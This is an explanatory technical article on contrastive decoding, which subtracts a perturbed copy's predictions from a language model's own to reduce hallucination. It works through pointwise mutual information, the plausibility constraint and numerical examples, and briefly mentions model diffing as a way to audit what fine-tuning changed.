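# Using a language model's disagreement with perturbed copies of itself as a signal of truthfulness and a tool of oversight

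## What it means to contrast a model with a perturbed copy of itself

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Self-contrast methods compare the probabilities from the intact model with those from a perturbed copy at the same position. The perturbed copy is the same model with something removed or damaged, such as its source document, the sharpness of an image, some of its layers, or its latest round of training. The two sets of probabilities differ where the missing piece affected the prediction, and a short formula can exaggerate this difference to make text that depends on the missing piece more probable.

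The idea goes back to 2015, when researchers wanted chatbots to give less bland replies. Since about 2023 it has mainly been used to reduce hallucination, meaning output that is false or that the source does not support. More recently, auditors have applied the same subtraction to versions of a model from before and after a stretch of training, to bring out behaviours that the training caused. In each case, the hope is that a model's disagreement with a perturbed copy of itself carries information that its ordinary output does not.

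### From logits to text

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding five to every logit leaves them unchanged, and a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

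Decoding is the step that picks a token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again until the text is complete. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that always taking the most probable token tends to produce repetitive and unnatural text. Sampling avoids this but occasionally draws a bad token, and the text that follows can drift off course.

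The probability a model gives an answer does not show whether the answer came from the prompt or from training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with Meta's LLaMA. The model was given a document containing the words "Argentina won the FIFA World Cups in 1978,1986 and 2022" and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. It answered "Two". The paper attributes this partly to outdated training data, in which two was the correct number. "Two" is prior-driven output, meaning that the model would give it a high probability even without the document. "Three" would have been grounded output, because it depends on the evidence in the document.

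"Three" is both faithful and factual in this case, because it agrees with the supplied source and with the world. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction when it sorts hallucinations into output that departs from the given source and output that is wrong about the world. The two standards would give different answers if the dates were swapped. If a model trained in 2023 is given an encyclopedia page from 2010, the faithful answer is "Two", while the model's prior, "Three", is closer to the facts. A method that favours grounded output will push towards "Two" here as strongly as it pushed towards "Three" before. Honesty is a third standard, which concerns whether a system's assertions match what the system itself represents as true. A model can be honest and mistaken, or faithful to a document that it represents as false.

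### The formula

Most of the methods share one rule, which they apply to every token in the vocabulary:

new logit = (1 + α) × intact logit − α × perturbed logit

The number α is the contrast strength. At α = 0 the rule returns the intact model's logits unchanged. The rule can be rearranged as the intact logit plus α times the difference between the two runs' logits, which is the form Wang, Xu and colleagues give as the general definition. Because the two weights always sum to one, the rule exaggerates disagreements between the intact model and the perturbed copy but leaves the logits unchanged where the two agree.

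Invented numbers for the World Cup question show the effect. Suppose that with the document the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.5, "Three" 0.4, and everything else (treated here as a single token) 0.1. Without the document it gives 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. Log probabilities can replace logits because the two differ only by a constant, so at α = 1 the rule amounts to squaring each intact probability, dividing by the perturbed one, and rescaling the results to sum to one.

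| Token | With document | Without document | Squared, then divided | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| "Three" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.20 | 0.89 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

"Three" was the second choice in the intact run and now wins easily. The document had made it eight times as probable, whereas "Two" had lost more than a third of its probability. In this example a very light touch is enough: greedy decoding switches from "Two" to "Three" once α passes about 0.09, and at α = 0.5 "Three" already has a probability of 0.70. (The quantity that the rule rewards, the log of how much more likely a token becomes once the model has the document, is pointwise mutual information, or PMI.)

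The formula contains no test for correctness. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for contrastive methods on images, gives the condition under which contrast helps. It improves a correct token's standing against a wrong one only if the correct token has the larger gap, meaning its intact logit minus its perturbed logit. If the wrong token has the larger gap, contrast makes matters worse. If the perturbation lowers both logits by the same amount, the gaps are equal and contrast doesn't change the tokens' relative standing, however large the drop.

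### The plausibility constraint

The difference between two runs is, on its own, a poor guide to what to write next. Two examples in *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave the method its name, show why. The method scored each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one, with no extra weight on the large model.

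In the first example, "1961" is a correct continuation of the prompt, and the large model gives it a probability of 0.1. The token "NetMessage" is absurd there, and the large model gives it a probability of three in a billion. The small model gives it a far lower probability, about eight in a hundred trillion. The difference is large on a logarithmic scale, so "NetMessage" gets a raw contrast of 10.6, well above that of "1961". Probabilities this small are close to noise, so their ratio can take almost any value.

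The other example shows the opposite problem. The models' vocabulary splits "unicorn" into two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the raw contrast is only 0.0006. A decoder that used only the contrast would choose some bad token on which the models happened to differ over "orn", the only sensible continuation.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues dealt with both problems using the plausibility constraint, which drops every token whose probability under the intact model (for them, the large model) is below β times that of the top token. They set β to 0.1. "NetMessage" is far below this threshold, so it is dropped. After "unic", the intact model gives "orn" a probability of 0.99, so no other token can reach the threshold and "orn" is chosen whatever its contrast. Because the threshold scales with the top token's probability, many tokens remain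 when many continuations are reasonable, and the contrast has no effect when only one is.

In the World Cup example, a β of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.05, and all three options pass. A β of 0.9 would set it at 0.45, and the rule would exclude "Three" before the contrast could promote it. The constraint therefore also limits the benefit of contrast, which cannot promote a grounded answer that the intact model ranks too low.

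At moderate strength, the general formula needs the constraint less than the raw contrast does, because it keeps the intact logit in the sum. At α = 1, "orn" keeps its high score when the two runs agree, and "NetMessage", on the figures from the 2022 paper, would lose to "1961" by a factor of at least ninety. This protection weakens as α grows, and by α = 2 a token with the numbers of "NetMessage" would outscore even a token to which both runs gave a probability of one. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, kept the constraint alongside the general formula, with α at 1 and β at 0.1, because a copy with a spoiled image still gets grammar and common sense right, and indiscriminate subtraction would penalize those correct predictions. Shi and colleagues published their formula for documents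 without any such cutoff. The difference matters when interpreting results, because Chen and colleagues found that the constraint changes a model's output even without any contrast.

Papers in this literature use α and β differently. Li, Holtzman and colleagues write α for the plausibility threshold, while *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) swaps the two symbols in the general formula. "We set α to 0.1" can therefore mean a weak contrast or a standard cutoff, depending on the paper.

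### From bland chatbots to a single model

The earliest version was meant to make dialogue systems less bland, not more truthful. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) addressed systems that answered nearly everything with "I don't know". When asked for a name, the baseline model ranked variants of that reply above any actual name. The reply is common in the training data and suits almost any question, so a system that looks for the most probable response keeps finding it. Li and colleagues instead scored each reply by its log-probability given the message, minus a fraction of its log-probability with no message, which favoured replies that the message made more likely. Replies became more varied and, on Twitter conversations, closer to what people had written. But the subtraction also penalised fluent language, and some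 outputs were ungrammatical, a problem the plausibility constraint would later address. Li and colleagues dealt with it by applying the penalty only to the first few words.

Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, ran one model on two lengths of context. In their main example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, the conversation moves on, and the model must then complete "My name is". Given the whole conversation, the model ranked "Alex" first at 1.9 per cent and "Natasha" second at 1.7. Given only the latest words, it ranked "Natasha" 3,358th. Combining the two runs by the general formula, at α = 0.5, raised "Natasha" to 20.5 per cent. They also tested the method on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. Every model improved, but the best strength of contrast was lower for larger models,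 falling from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 for the largest GPT-3.

Around the same time, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used contrast to steer a model away from toxic language. It trained one copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, subtracted the toxic copy's logits from the harmless copy's, and added the difference to the logits of the original model. A simpler variant used the original model in place of the harmless copy, which gives exactly the general formula, with the toxic copy as the one subtracted. That variant cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52 per cent to 19, but it also made the text less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, doubled from about 25 to 52. With both trained copies, the chance of a toxic continuation fell to about 13 per cent and perplexity rose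 only to 32.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues later introduced contrastive decoding, which uses an off-the-shelf large model (the "expert") and small model (the "amateur") and needs no special training. Their main pair was OPT-13B and OPT-125M, from the same family but a hundredfold different in size, and they repeated the work with GPT-2. They reasoned that small models repeat themselves and lose coherence more than large ones do, so the tendencies a large model shares with a small one are disproportionately its faults. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares contrastive decoding to removing background noise from a recording.

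In the test, each model continued the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia entries and stories for another 256 tokens. Crowdworkers compared the text produced by contrastive decoding with text from nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability, and typical sampling, which scores well on variety. They preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling and 6.4 times as often as typical sampling. The ratios for fluency were smaller, at 1.4 and 3.5, and the workers found nucleus sampling more fluent for stories by GPT-2. Removing the plausibility constraint lowered a score for resemblance to human writing, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.92 to 0.01.

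None of this measured factuality. One sample selected for the paper is on topic and reads well, but it wrongly describes a 1991 Sonic the Hedgehog game as the spiritual successor to one released in 1994.

In a side experiment, they used the same model as expert and amateur, and without any contrast the text became repetitive. In another, they used a very crude amateur, a table of three-word sequences, and quality suffered because its mistakes were not the large model's mistakes. A useful copy has to exaggerate the mistakes the intact model tends to make. They also pointed out that the old dialogue method is a special case of theirs, in which one model is run with a full and a shortened context, and they suggested contrasting earlier and later checkpoints of one model. Later researchers took up both ideas.

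### What researchers perturb

In context-aware decoding (CAD), the method of Shi and colleagues, the perturbed run gets the question without the document. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from Leng and colleagues, instead adds random noise to the image given to a vision-language model. In their example, a photograph of a black banana, "black" loses probability as the noise increases and the usual banana colours gain it, so the noisy run shows what the model would have answered from language alone. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tries shrinking or editing the image, and *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) distorts sound. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, leave the image unchanged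 and disrupt the instruction with a prefix such as "You are a confused object detector". With the prefix, the models they tested reported more objects that were not in the image, typically ones that often appear beside the objects that were.

Other methods leave the input unchanged and interfere with the network. DoLa (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes a prediction from one of the model's earlier layers and subtracts it from the final one. In the paper's example, which concerns the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every depth, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains only in the higher layers, so the difference favours "Olympia". At each token, DoLa uses the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's. DeCoRe (Gema and colleagues) switches off retrieval heads, the parts of the network that copy information from the context.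 It also raises and lowers α with the intact model's uncertainty.

A last group of methods compares models with different training. Induce-then-contrast decoding, as *DHI* (2026) describes it, typically fine-tunes the copy on false material and then subtracts the falsehoods it has learned. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model with the version from before it was trained to follow instructions, to isolate what that training added. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the research company Goodfire, uses logit diff amplification to make rare behaviours caused by training frequent enough to find before release. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies a related technique to fine-tuned models.

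| What differs | The perturbed copy | What the subtraction is meant to remove | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Receives the question without the source | Answers from training that ignore the source | CAD |
| Image | Receives a noisy picture | Guesses from language habits and from objects that usually occur together | VCD |
| Instruction | Receives a misleading role or prompt | Objects that the model reports without visual support | Instruction contrastive decoding |
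| Layers | Stops at an earlier layer | Plausible guesses that form before factual recall | DoLa |
| Attention heads | Runs with its retrieval heads off | Output that does not draw on retrieved information | DeCoRe |
| Model size | Is a much smaller model of the same family | Repetition, drift and generic phrasing | Contrastive decoding |
| Training stage | Is the model before a given stretch of training | Whatever the model already did before that training | Logit diff amplification |
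| Weights | Has had extra training on false or toxic text | The falsehoods or toxicity it picked up | Induce-then-contrast decoding, DExperts |

The third column lists what each perturbation is intended to do, and some of these are safer assumptions than others. Withholding a document removes one known input, so any change in the prediction is due to its absence. Adding noise to an image or removing a set of attention heads does damage that nobody has fully catalogued, and the claim that this damage brings out the intact model's own errors is a hypothesis about a particular network. A copy of a different size is strictly speaking another model, which is why most later work alters the original instead. Doing so can also save computation, since a second run can double the amount needed, whereas DoLa gets both of its predictions from a single pass and adds only a small delay.

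The training-stage row also differs from the others in purpose. CAD and DoLa are meant to improve the output. An auditor amplifies what fine-tuning changed in order to find harm it may have done, so a worse output can be more useful.

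## What the difference measures in theory

Context-aware decoding (CAD) withholds the document from the perturbed copy. The difference between the two runs is then the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the document and the output, which measures how strongly they depend on each other. An output can depend strongly on the document and still be false. The PMI interpretation also requires assumptions about the perturbed copy that many of the other methods do not meet.

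### Pointwise mutual information

Write x for the question, c for the document and y for a possible answer. The rules of probability give two ways of breaking up the joint probability of document and answer:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | c, x) = p(y | x) × p(c | x, y)

Dividing the last two expressions by p(c | x) × p(y | x) and taking logs gives

log p(y | c, x) − log p(y | x) = log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x)

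The left side is the log of how much more likely the document makes the answer, and the right side is the log of how much more likely the answer makes the document. In the World Cup example, the document made "Three" eight times as probable. If the model's probabilities are consistent, then learning that the answer is "Three" must also make that document eight times as probable. This is reasonable, since we would expect to find a page listing three winning years if Argentina had won three times.

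*DIVER* (Lu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) computes the right side of the equation. Where several next tokens are plausible, the model drafts a short continuation from each, and DIVER uses a reversed prompt to measure how much each draft raises the probability of the original input. In translation from Arabic to English with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the better of two versions had an average quality score of 29.7, compared with 27.1 for CAD and 25.4 for greedy decoding. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reversing the direction, because DIVER also scores whole phrases instead of single tokens and gives PMI twice the weight.

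CAD uses the left side. In terms of probabilities, the general formula becomes

new probability ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to one. CAD starts from the intact model's probability and multiplies it by the PMI ratio raised to the power α. "Three" gains a factor of 8 at α = 1 and 64 at α = 2, before rescaling. If the document has no bearing on the answer, the ratio is one for every token and, as Shi and colleagues point out, no value of α changes anything.

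The log ratio is positive for some tokens and negative for others. Its average, weighted by the intact model's own probabilities, is never negative. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL = Σ p(y | c, x) × log [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)], summed over all y

In the World Cup example it comes to 0.5 × (−0.47) + 0.4 × 2.08 + 0.1 × (−0.41), or about 0.56 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

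Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, call this quantity the persuasion score of a context. Its average over many contexts is the mutual information between context and answer, which they call susceptibility. They measured both in Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using questions on 122 topics about real and invented people, places and things. With open questions, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was significantly less susceptible for real ones than for invented ones on 73 of the topics, which is consistent with a firm prior making a model's answers change less when a document contradicts it.

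### From dependence to truth

Suppose the document in the World Cup example wrongly adds 1990, when Argentina lost the final, to the country's wins, so that it supports "Four". If this document raises the probability of "Four" from 0.05 to 0.4, as the accurate document did for "Three", the ratio is again eight, and contrast at α = 1 raises the probability of the false answer to 0.89, the same value the true answer reached.

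A well-informed model might resist such a document, but contrast weakens that resistance. Suppose a model with up-to-date training gives "Three" a probability of 0.90 without the document and "Four" only 0.01. The false document moves these to 0.70 and 0.20, so greedy decoding still gives the right answer. But "Four" is now twenty times as probable as before. Contrast at α = 1 raises its probability to 0.86, and any α above about 0.39 puts it first. The usual plausibility constraint, with β at 0.1, does not exclude "Four", because 0.20 is well above a tenth of 0.70. The intact model had discounted the document because of what it learned in training, and the subtraction gives that knowledge less weight.

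Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Shi and colleagues tested CAD on datasets including NQ-Swap, which pairs questions with documents in which the correct answer has been replaced by a random name. An answer is scored as correct if it gives that name. This is a sensible test of faithfulness to the document, but a high score means that the model reliably repeats planted falsehoods.

The size of the shift is an imperfect measure of how much evidence a document contains. Du and colleagues compared plain statements with versions that began with "Definitely". For yes-or-no questions, the assertive versions tended to have higher persuasion scores, although the extra word adds no evidence. They suggest that the model may simply associate "definitely" with "Yes". For open questions, relevance mattered more than tone. Statements about the entity in question had significantly more effect than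 statements about other entities on 95 to 100 per cent of topics, depending on the model. For yes-or-no questions, the range was 83 to 100 per cent, so for some models and topics, relevant statements did not move the answer significantly more than irrelevant ones.

Another limitation of KL divergence is that it measures the size of a change but not its direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a score for movement towards a target answer that the user names. In its simplest form, the score is the rise in the target's probability, which would be 0.35 for "Three" in the original World Cup example. The paper tests the score on 500 questions about official languages, each with a false context, such as a statement that Brazil's official language is French, and with the false answer as the target. Some contexts scored highly even though the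 model's top answer did not change, so a test of final answers alone would have missed their influence. To measure movement towards the truth, the user would have to name the true answer as the target, so the score is of little use for finding out what the true answer is.

A high PMI is therefore evidence for a claim only as far as we have independent reason to trust the document. It is not evidence of honesty, because a model that represented the claim as false but repeated it anyway would produce the same score.

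### What the copy should know

PMI is also very sensitive to the probability without the document when that probability is small. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the PMI ratio for an answer cannot exceed one divided by its probability without the document. "Two", which starts at 0.8, could become at most 1.25 times as probable, however clearly a document supported it. "Three", which starts at 0.05, could become twenty times as probable, and a token that starts at one in a million could become a million times as probable. PMI is therefore biased towards rare tokens, and it magnifies errors in their estimated probabilities. If the right figure for a token is one in 100,000 and the perturbed copy gives one in a million, the ratio is ten times too large, even though the two probabilities differ by less than 0.00001.

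There is also the matter of what the copy is supposed to estimate. The term p(y | x) in the derivation is a marginal probability, an average over all the documents that might have accompanied the question, weighted by how likely each one is:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | c, x), summed over all c

A model given only the question predicts what follows a question with nothing before it, which in its training data might be a quiz or a forum thread. It does not compute this average, so its probabilities only approximate the marginal, and the approximation may not be close.

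Some methods estimate the marginal with a separate model. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) trained one on both news articles and their summaries, because there were too few summaries to train a good model on those alone. They subtracted the marginal because, they argued, an uncertain model tends to fall back on words that are frequent in its training data. They found that entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, was higher at the first word of a hallucination than at faithful words, so they applied PMI only where entropy passed a threshold. This lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human summaries, by about 1 per cent, compared with about 3.1 per cent when they applied PMI at every step.

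One can test the PMI interpretation directly by measuring both sides of the equation. In the World Cup example, adding the document raises the odds of "Three" against "Two" from 1:16 to 4:5, a factor of 12.8. A consistent model would also make the document 12.8 times as probable after "Three" as after "Two". *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a coefficient that measures this consistency as the correlation between the two quantities over many pairs of answers and pieces of evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests a more basic requirement. It asks models for the probabilities of related future events in separate conversations and checks whether a single probability distribution could produce all the replies. If a model fails such tests, one can still subtract one run from the other, but the result no longer equals the amount by which the answer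 predicts the document.

#### Surface form competition

The choice of baseline matters even when there is no document. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied multiple-choice questions, which were usually answered by picking the option with the highest probability. In one question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The model spreads its probability over every possible string, including strings that are not among the options. "Bathtub" is a good answer and a common word, so it takes probability that might have gone to "Whirlpool bath". Because different wordings of the same idea compete in this way, a correct option with many common synonyms or an unusual phrasing can lose to a wrong answer in everyday words.

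Dividing by the option's probability without the question corrects for this. But Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of that probability varied wildly when the model received no prompt, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not been trained to predict isolated fragments of text. Their solution, domain-conditional PMI, keeps a few words that establish what kind of text should follow. The baseline for the bath question is the option's probability after "the answer is:", and for questions about causes it is the probability after "because".

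In one of their examples, the options to complete "The bar closed because" are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives the first a higher probability, but the second scores higher when each option's probability is divided by its probability after "because" alone. The researchers then tested the explanation by reversing the order, so that the model predicted "the bar closed" from each possible cause. The predicted string was now the same for every option, so different wordings could not compete for probability. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 in the original order. In the reversed order, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 after either one.

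Domain-conditional PMI gave the best or joint best score on between 63 and 87 per cent of the datasets, depending on the size of the model. But on ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, it lowered the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent. Many of the correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, such as a description of ocean water evaporating and condensing to form clouds. A model can give an answer a high probability before seeing the question because the answer is true and often repeated, and dividing by that probability discards useful information.

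For summaries, the baseline can include the topic. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, give the example of an article that predicts a successful 2017 for many Scottish businesses. The method of van der Poel and colleagues produced a summary in which the Scottish Chambers of Commerce "issued a warning" about the economy. Warnings are common in economic news, and a baseline that does not know the topic gives the word little probability, so "warning" receives credit that belongs to the topic. PMI can be split to show this (leaving out x, and assuming that the document determines its topic):

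log [p(y | c) / p(y)] = log [p(y | topic) / p(y)] + log [p(y | c) / p(y | topic)]

Suppose that "warning" has a probability of 0.001 in general, 0.02 in economic news and 0.02 given this article. The ordinary PMI ratio is 20, but the topic accounts for all of it, so the article itself contributes a factor of one. Chae and colleagues kept only the article's contribution, using three keywords from the article to represent the topic, and the summary changed to say that the Chambers expected a "successful" year. Over the whole test set, an automatic score for faithfulness rose only slightly, from 60.1 to 60.8 out of 100. They also checked 500 summaries by hand and found 120 errors where the keywords had not captured the topic properly.

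"Removing the evidence" is therefore ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how much information the baseline should keep. If the baseline has too little, the difference includes what the model could have predicted from the topic or the form of the question without the document. The difference leaves out part of the evidence's effect if the baseline has too much, as when the copy keeps the article's first sentence.

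### Evidence, prior and shared errors

The same issue appears in a simple model of what the subtraction does. Split the intact logit for each token into a prior part P, which the model would have produced anyway, and an evidence part E, which the document or image adds. If the perturbed copy keeps all of P and none of E, then

new logit = (1 + α) × (P + E) − α × P = P + (1 + α) × E

The difference between the runs is only E, the evidence. Contrast increases the weight of the evidence but leaves the weight of the prior unchanged, so a strong enough prior can still outweigh the evidence.

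Real copies depart from this ideal. If the copy keeps 90 per cent of the evidence, contrast at α = 1 multiplies E by 1.1 instead of 2. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple classifier using the internal states of copies given a damaged image or instruction could still rank a present object above an absent one 78 to 94 per cent of the time, so the evidence largely cancels along with the prior. Damage can also change the prior. If noise in an image makes the copy's prior differ from the intact model's by D, the new logit contains −α × D, a term unrelated to what the image shows.

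When a document is withheld, the split looks exact only because the prior is defined as whatever the model predicts without the document. The model may use its training differently when it has the document. An article about Lionel Messi that never mentions how many titles Argentina has won could still make "Three" more probable, because it prompts the model to use something it learned about the 2022 final. The PMI of "Three" would be high even though the article doesn't support it, so PMI cannot separate an answer that the document states from one that it only prompts the model to recall.

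Errors can be treated in the same way. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, write each logit as the one an ideal model would give plus an error. If the intact model's error is e and the copy's error is k times as large, the error after contrast is

(1 + α) × e − α × k × e = (1 − α(k − 1)) × e

| The copy's error | Error after contrast at α = 1 |
|---|---|
| None | Doubled |
| Same size as the intact model's | Unchanged |
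| Twice as large | Removed |
| Three times as large | Reversed |

Contrast leaves in place the errors that two runs share, though it is often said to remove them. The difference between the runs excludes equal errors, but the general formula adds that difference to the intact logit, which still contains the error. Suppose that a model wrongly gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.3, and that a travel article that does not mention the capital changes neither figure. The two runs agree completely, so the signal is zero and the model outputs "Sydney" at every value of α. Contrast only reduces an error that the perturbation makes worse. This seriously limits disagreement as a warning sign, because a false belief that the perturbation leaves unchanged produces no disagreement.

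The problem is worse for CAD, in the first row of the table. If the model takes a figure from the wrong line of a table in the document, the mistake occurs only in the run that has the document, so CAD strengthens it just as it would a correct reading.

Tao and colleagues also consider independent errors, which do not cancel. The spread of the combined error is then √((1 + α)² + α²k²) times that of the intact model. With α = 1 and a copy whose errors are twice as large (k = 2), the result is about 2.8 times as noisy as using the intact model alone. Their method therefore contrasts two closely related models. They make the stronger one by moving a fine-tuned model's weights slightly further in the direction that fine-tuning moved them, and use the fine-tuned model itself as the weaker one. For DeepSeek-7B-Chat, average accuracy on law, mathematics and logic rose from 49.8 to 50.8 per cent.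 The analysis assumes that errors are normally distributed around zero. Systematic falsehoods are not, so the analysis gives more reason to expect contrast to reduce noise than to expect it to correct misconceptions.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng et al., 2024) describes the contrast between a large and a small model as extrapolation rather than the removal of a prior. If a token's logit is higher in the large model than in the small one, it may well be higher still in an even larger model. Subtracting the small model's logits extends this trend.

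Their theorem assumes that each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of the model's size. Each token can have its own line. A token with a logit of 2 in the small model and 5 in the large one would then reach 8 in a model as far above the large one, on the logarithmic scale, as the large one is above the small. The general formula at α = 1 gives the same number, 2 × 5 − 2 = 8. For any α, contrast returns the logits of a hypothetical model of size

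hypothetical size = large size × (large size / small size)^α

Chang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which divides the small model's logits by a temperature T and subtracts the result from the large model's logits. Their T corresponds to α = 1/(T − 1), so T = 2 gives α = 1. The hypothetical size is (large size^T / small size)^(1/(T − 1)). For Pythia models of 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters with T = 2, this is 6.9 billion squared divided by 70 million, or about 680 billion. At this T, their formula gives half the hypothetical model's logits, which keeps the ranking of tokens but makes the probabilities more even.

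The corresponding model size grows quickly with the strength of contrast, α. For the same pair, α = 0.5 corresponds to about 69 billion parameters and α = 2 to about 67 trillion. Two small models can't be expected to determine the predictions of a model thousands of times larger, so the straight-line assumption is bound to fail at some point. Chang and colleagues suggest it fails sooner on some tasks than on others, which would explain why the best strength varies with the task. The theorem also gives a reason to choose two models from one family, because if their training data differed, the extrapolation would extend the differences between the datasets along with the effect of size.

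One failure follows directly from the straight lines. Chang and colleagues describe a question with clues that make "Bees" the obvious answer, so that even the tiny model gets it right. The large model also recognises "Invertebrates" as a possibility, which the tiny model hardly considers. With invented logits, the problem looks like this:

| Token | Small model | Large model | After contrast at α = 1 |
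|---|---|---|---|
| "Bees" | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| "Invertebrates" | 2 | 7 | 12 |

The large model gives "Bees" about 7.4 times the probability of "Invertebrates", but after contrast "Invertebrates" leads by the same factor. Its probability under the large model is about 0.14 times that of "Bees", so it passes a plausibility constraint of 0.1. It is also a worse answer, since many invertebrates cannot fly. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". When the small model already gives an answer a high probability, the large model has little room to raise it, so contrast gives the answer a low score even if it is a good one. PMI is biased towards rare tokens for the same reason, since it also penalises answers that were probable to begin with.

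Their remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, extrapolates probabilities instead of logits. A probability cannot pass one, so a token such as "Bees" that is already near the top levels off. The method uses several models of intermediate size and fits each token's probability with a curve that flattens exponentially:

p(s) = p∞ + a × e^(−b(s − d))

Here s is the logarithm of the model's size, p∞ is the probability that an infinitely large model would give, and a, b and d set the shape of the curve. (For rising probabilities, the method fits one minus the probability.) Fitting curves for every token during generation would be slow, so Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model until a single subtraction gave approximately the limiting probabilities. The method takes no more computation to run than ordinary contrast.

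They tested the new method on LAMBADA, a last-word prediction task, using passages whose correct word was among the model's twenty most probable tokens. Pythia 6.9B had a perplexity (lower is better) of 2.264 alone, 2.237 with ordinary contrast and 2.132 with the new method, which was better than the 2.188 of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Results on a set of science questions also support their diagnosis. The new method and ordinary contrast performed almost equally when the model had only the question, but the new method did much better when the prompt included the relevant facts, which made the answers easy.

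Chang and colleagues note that size is only one possible axis. The same reasoning could apply to models that differ in how much toxic text they trained on, how much context they receive or how many layers they use. On this view, CAD predicts the output of an imaginary model that depends on the document even more than the real one does. Larger models tend to be more accurate, so there is some reason to expect a trend in size to lead towards the truth, but a trend towards greater dependence on a document leads towards whatever the document says.

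### Methods without an exact PMI interpretation

PMI requires both runs to come from the same probability distribution, with a piece of the input known in one run and unknown in the other. Withholding a document meets this requirement, subject to the doubts about the marginal. Shortening a conversation also meets it, and the difference then measures the PMI between the omitted words and the next token.

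Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) fits the PMI interpretation only loosely, because the noisy image still contains some information. If the copy gave the probabilities that a careful observer would assign after seeing the noisy image, the difference would be the PMI between the output and the detail lost to noise. But there is no particular reason to expect vision-language models to do this, and they may respond to the noise itself.

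Instruction contrastive decoding adds an input instead of removing one. Let z be the misleading instruction and v the image. The difference is log p(y | v, x) − log p(y | v, x, z), which is minus the PMI between the output and the instruction. The method therefore favours tokens that the misleading instruction made less probable. For these to be the tokens that the image supports, the instruction must happen to discourage those tokens in particular.

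Layer contrast has no PMI interpretation, because both predictions come from the same input. DoLa, as *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* describes it, passes an intermediate layer's internal state straight to the output stage that normally follows the last layer. The difference then reflects what the later layers computed, which could be a recalled fact or a grammatical correction. *PruneCD* (2025) argues that predictions taken this early are often too flat and uninformative for a useful contrast. If the early prediction is completely flat, subtracting it shifts every token's logit by the same amount, and the formula reduces to multiplying the intact logits by 1 + α. This halves the sampling temperature at α = 1 and has no effect under greedy decoding. PruneCD instead removes some layers and runs the remaining ones to the end, which produces a weaker but still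 informative copy. This contrast has no PMI interpretation either, nor does the one in DeCoRe, whose copy runs with certain attention heads switched off.

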